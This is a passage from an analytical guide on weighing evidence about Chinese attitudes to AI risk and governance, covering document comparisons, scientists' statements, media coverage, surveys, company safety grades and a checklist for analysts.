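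His original review already contained reasons for caution. Developers can run a benchmark themselves without its owner updating anything, and SuperCLUE had also published a separate security benchmark in December 2024 with a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. An inactive web page is therefore weak evidence that an organisation has lost interest. A fair test would also include Western safety benchmarks from 2023, since researchers in many countries build a benchmark, publish a paper about it and move on.

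Repeating a check is among the easiest ways to test a reading. Ding could correct himself only because he had made a definite claim and then looked again. Analysts can similarly use the internet regulator's registry to check which services have filed, but not how safe they are.

### Comparing documents in Chinese and English

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 30 Chinese documents with 14 American ones, all in the original languages. They went through each document line by line and marked 430 passages about a type of risk or a way of governing AI, then judged how far the two countries' documents agreed on each subject.

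They found strong overlap on two risks: unreliable systems and systems that give users too little information about how they work. Overlap was moderate on bias, cybersecurity, dangerous capabilities and two other technical subjects, and weak on privacy. The two sides agreed less about how to govern AI than about its risks.

Chinese and American documents both mention dangerous chemicals, but reading the Chinese revealed a difference that a keyword search would have missed. CAICT's benchmark put these chemicals under "content security", in a subcategory with gambling and pornography, so it tested whether a model would produce forbidden text. In his 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden asked how much a model would add to what a would-be weapon maker could already find on the internet. A model could pass the Chinese test by refusing to name a poison and still help someone who phrased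 the request more cleverly.

The sample has problems. Documents from the American executive branch supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, many from the Biden order, which has since been rescinded. The Chinese sample has 13 company documents, compared with three in the American sample, and includes two expert draft laws. The researchers correctly describe these drafts as proposals but still use them as evidence of overlap on subjects such as licensing. They were looking for topics the two governments could discuss, so they described the areas of strong and moderate overlap in detail and only listed the weak ones.

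Another weakness would be easy to fix. Two of the researchers rated each area of overlap independently and settled their disagreements by discussion, but the team did not calculate how often they agreed. One common measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for agreement by chance. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two people give the same label to 80 passages out of 100 and would have agreed on 60 by chance. They agreed on 20 more passages than chance would produce, out of a possible 40, so kappa is 0.5. Without such a figure, readers can't tell how much a rating of "moderate" reflects the documents rather than the judgment of the people who rated them.

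Even a perfect comparison of texts can't show what officials or companies do. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest interviews with experts as a next step.

### Scientists' public statements

A Chinese scientist who warns about AI may be worried, may want to look farsighted, or may be repeating an official message. Karson Elmgren tried to separate these motives in Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*. He examined years of statements by Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence; Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab; and Zhang Bo, a founder of the field in China who teaches at Tsinghua University.

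Elmgren thinks experts have considerable freedom to say what they believe when the leadership has not settled on a position. He doubts that their warnings are a show for foreigners, because most of the statements he found were in Chinese and on Chinese platforms, and many came from speeches to purely Chinese audiences. This is good evidence that the warnings aren't a show for foreigners, but they could still be one for Chinese officials, funders or colleagues.

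He thinks scientists are more likely to be performing if their interest is recent and has little substance. By that standard Huang looks sincere, since he wrote about machines surpassing the human brain in 2015, co-wrote a paper on the risks of artificial general intelligence in 2021 and signed an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause. Yet his academy has produced little safety research. Zhou began speaking publicly about safety more recently, but his laboratory does some of the best Chinese work on dangerous capabilities. An institution's research budget is probably better evidence of what it will do than how long its director has been worried.

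Zhang's case shows why an analyst should also look for other interests. He warned about unreliable AI before ChatGPT appeared, but he is chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells AI security products. In 2022 he dismissed one danger, that people would use AI to make weapons, and worried more about deepfake fraud.

Elmgren chose the three partly because they were among the most vocal on safety, so his article can't show how common their concerns are. If a scientist gave up money or influence because of a safety concern, that would be stronger evidence than any of these speeches.

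Collections of official statements have a bigger selection problem. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) compiles remarks that suggest China is willing to cooperate. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence. The memo quotes Xi at the 2026 World AI Forum calling for measures "to forestall loss of control". Neither the 2024 plenum clause nor the 2025 readout named that danger, so the quote strengthens the case that loss of control is on the leadership's agenda.

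Xi's mention of shared dangers is weaker evidence of what he privately expects, because in the same remarks he called for a global governance framework, which gives him a diplomatic reason to mention them. An analyst could test the memo's broader claim by collecting all the leadership's speeches on AI over a few years, including those about growth and self-reliance, and counting how many mention loss of control.

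### Chinese coverage of Western warnings

For a May 2026 article in AI Frontiers, Calvin Duff collected 61 Chinese media sources about four Western essays on superintelligence. "AI 2027" and "The Adolescence of Technology", the latter by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, each attracted more than 20 articles, and Duff estimated that each essay reached over a million readers. He found that 85 per cent of the sources took no position on the essay they described.

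Duff calls the overall pattern "serious, sympathetic engagement". The coverage was serious, since some outlets published long and faithful summaries, but a neutral summary is not necessarily sympathetic. A technology editor might run one because Amodei is famous or because disaster attracts readers. A researcher could separate interest in the danger from interest in Western AI celebrities by comparing these articles with coverage of equally prominent Western essays that dismiss the danger.

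Only 43 per cent of the sources mentioned US-China competition, although it was a central theme of all four essays. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet, translated almost all of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singled out the Communist Party as a threat. A recruitment firm's translation replaced "CCP" with "large state entities". Duff thinks editors probably made most of these choices themselves, because the originals are freely available in China and some sources discussed the passages about China.

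The cuts matter to anyone who uses this coverage to predict how talks between the two countries will go. A Chinese reader could learn Amodei's argument about uncontrollable machines from a WeChat summary without learning that he sees the Chinese government as one of the main dangers. Two people at the same meeting could then wrongly believe they had read the same essay. Duff's evidence supports his view that many Chinese specialists already know the basic arguments about loss of control, but it is less useful for judging whether they accept them.

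### What surveys of experts and the public ask

The best-known international survey of AI researchers, from 2023, had 2,778 respondents and asked for the probability that AI would lead to human extinction or a similar catastrophe. There seems to be no comparable recent survey of researchers in China, so analysts rely on a few prominent scientists or on surveys of other groups.

Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, asked 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University about the risks of AI. Eighty per cent agreed that AI would do more good than harm for society. A longer version compares this with a 2022 Ipsos poll, in which 78 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, against 35 per cent of Americans. University College London found public attitudes to AI in China "strikingly positive", according to the South China Morning Post's *Less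 than 10% of Chinese public worried about AI destroying jobs* (2026).

These results are good evidence of general optimism, but they tell us little about what people think of frontier risk. Someone who thought AI had a 90 per cent chance of making life much better and a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone could honestly agree that it would do more good than harm. The finding on jobs is also a reason not to infer official views from public opinion, or public opinion from official views. The Party's study guide on the 2024 plenum listed changes to employment among the dangers of AI, but few members of the public seem to worry about them.

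Students at the country's two leading universities are an unusual group. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), who analysed attitudes to AI using China's national survey of scientific literacy, note that earlier research found more support for AI among highly educated people and more anxiety among older people and workers in traditional industries. The students' views may still be a useful guide to those of future engineers and officials.

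A survey's publication date can mislead too. *Public risk perception of generative artificial intelligence based on the MIMIC model* (Chen, Zhuang and Qian, 2025) examines how the Chinese public perceives the risks of generative AI. The journal received the article in June 2024, before DeepSeek released R1, so it is not evidence of public opinion after that release.

The wording in Chinese is at least as important as the sample. Consider two invented questions:

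- 您是否担心人工智能的安全问题? ("Do you worry about the safety/security problems of AI?")
- 您是否担心人类将来无法关闭某个人工智能系统? ("Do you worry that people will one day be unable to switch off an AI system?")

Someone worried only about leaked personal data could answer yes to the first question and no to the second. If a foreign newspaper translated the first question as one about "AI safety", its readers might think the respondent feared a catastrophe. Translation is much less likely to change the meaning of the second question, because it names an event.

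Experiments can show more than opinion polls about who influences people. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes an online experiment from April 2026 with 635 Chinese adults. The experiment varied whether the risk was visible or invisible and whether the information came from scientists, the government, AI companies, traditional media, popular science commentators or an AI system, and it measured trust and fear. This design could help show whether a warning from a scientist like Huang carries more weight with the public than one from an official. But it has 12 combinations with only about 53 people in each, so small differences between any two would be hard to detect. The participants also came from a commercial online panel, which may not resemble the population.

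Respondents may hide opinions that seem politically risky, and a list experiment is one way to measure those opinions. Half of the respondents see four harmless statements about AI and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as that the government underestimates the danger of losing control of AI. In an invented example, if the first group agrees with 1.9 statements on average and the second with 2.2, about 30 per cent of respondents probably agree with the sensitive statement, though nobody has revealed an individual answer. The method needs a large sample, and a researcher in China might not get permission to include the sensitive statement.

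### Grading companies from public documents

The Future of Life Institute bases its AI Safety Index mainly on published documents. For the July 2026 edition, seven reviewers looked at 37 indicators in six areas and graded each company in each area. The table shows the three Chinese companies and, for comparison, the highest- and lowest-scoring American companies that passed.

| Area | Zhipu (Z.ai) | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Meta | Anthropic |
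|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | D+ | C+ |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | D- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | C- | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | D+ | B |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | D+ | B+ |
| Overall | D- | D- | F | D+ | C+ |

Zhipu and Alibaba beat Meta on current harms, the area where a company has the least control over the evidence. It includes four sets of outside benchmark results, along with privacy, incidents and military use. In most other areas the reviewers depended more on what a company had chosen to disclose, and the Chinese companies did worse. Some of the gap between Chinese and American companies is therefore probably due to differences in how much they publish.

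The risk assessment grades are the hardest to interpret. They cover tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release and rewards for people who report flaws. An F could mean that a company ran no serious tests for frontier risk, or that it ran some and kept them private. Regulators' own tests of chatbots before launch do little to show which is true, because they mostly concern forbidden content. The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it can't verify what companies claim.

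Some indicators on information sharing also suit American companies better. They include reporting to a process run by the G7, which China does not belong to, and signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Another is whether a company answered the institute's own questionnaire. Zhipu did, but Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't, and neither did Mistral or xAI.

The institute took some care to avoid misjudging Chinese companies. It gave the reviewers a summary of Chinese rules for each area, and one of the seven reviewers was Zeng Yi, who works on AI safety in Beijing. But it keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers agreed about DeepSeek. Publishing the range of grades would help, even without names.

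Colville asked chatbots only a few questions, so a larger test is needed. Outsiders could also run that test, since DeepSeek and Alibaba release versions of their models that anyone can download. The results would be better evidence about a model's safeguards than a missing policy document, though they would not show what the company had tested.

### What 15 China researchers warned about

In informal interviews, 15 researchers who study China described the mistakes they saw most often. Twelve worked at universities and three at think tanks, mainly in the Netherlands, Denmark and Britain. Their subjects ranged from law and history to the media and foreign policy. The interviewers found most of the researchers through their own contacts, so the interviews record what some experienced researchers worry about and don't measure how often the mistakes occur.

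Many researchers warned against treating China as one actor. The Communist Party has more than 90 million members, and one researcher pointed out that Xi has only 24 hours in a day. An analyst who attributes a textbook for officials to Xi, or a professor's draft law to "Beijing", makes this mistake. Several researchers also objected to writing that sets out to show China is good or bad. One was tired of student papers that explained Chinese behaviour by quoting Confucius without offering data.

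They disagreed about how different China is. Some thought ordinary political science methods should work there as well as anywhere else, and that too many specialists never compare China with another country. Others said some Western theories, such as those that assume competitive elections, don't fit. Both groups would probably object to a claim that Chinese companies ignore their safety promises if it included no figures for companies elsewhere.

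Nearly all of them thought it important to read Chinese, but they disagreed about how well an analyst needs to read it. One researcher uses machine translation to decide whether a document is worth reading, then checks the important words in the original. This method is realistic for an analyst with limited Chinese, provided they know which words to check.

Several researchers also described pressure to sound more certain than they were. Confident arguments help academic careers, and public audiences lose interest when a speaker mentions unfamiliar officials. But one researcher worried that scholars who qualify everything will have no influence and leave public debate to people who know less.

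### Missing texts and guarded answers

Some of the evidence is getting harder to obtain. CSET (2025) reports that China's standards body has become less open and often withholds the full text of new standards for generative AI for months. China formulated its main standard for generative AI services in April 2025 and published it two months later. That December, CSET still lacked the full final texts of the standards on training data and on data annotation.

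Such delays make foreign analysts more likely to rely on drafts, which officials publish for comment. Given what happened with the 2023 generative AI rules, an analyst who has only a draft should call it a draft every time and check for the final version before repeating a claim.

Interviews in China could fill some of the gaps, but they take time. One of the 15 researchers spent the first six months of a year in China gaining access to people, without conducting a single interview. Another said that the consent forms Western universities require can frighten Chinese interviewees. The people who agree to talk to a foreigner about AI may also be those with the most international contacts, whose views are probably closer to the foreigner's own.

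The researchers disagreed about self-censorship. Some believed that everyone who works on China does it, often by choosing a safer subject. Others thought the problem was exaggerated, because academic journals abroad readily publish critical findings. One researcher described pressure in the opposite direction, from an editor who wanted a chapter to be more critical of China than the evidence justified.

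Because of self-censorship, silence is also weak evidence of agreement. For example, Chinese ethicists and safety researchers may disagree even if an analyst finds no published quarrel between them. Criticism published despite the risk is more informative, but it may come from someone unusually brave or well connected.

### A checklist for one new document

An analyst with an afternoon to spend on a new Chinese text about AI could work through the following steps:

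1. Find the Chinese title and the Chinese wording of any sentence you plan to quote. If you are relying on a translation, note who made it, even if it is official.
2. Identify who issued the text and whom it binds. Check whether it is a draft, a final version or a proposal by scholars.
3. Compare it with earlier versions, and look for deletions as well as additions.
4. For 安全, write down what the text protects and from what. For 可控, write down who controls what. If the text doesn't settle the question, say so.
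5. Read the sentences on either side, then check how much of the whole document is about your subject.
6. Write your reading in one sentence, followed by the most plausible alternative. Ask how likely this text would be if the alternative were true.
7. Look for something the issuer has done that costs money, time or influence, and find out whether similar organisations in other countries do the same.
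8. Write down what would prove you wrong, and set a date to check.
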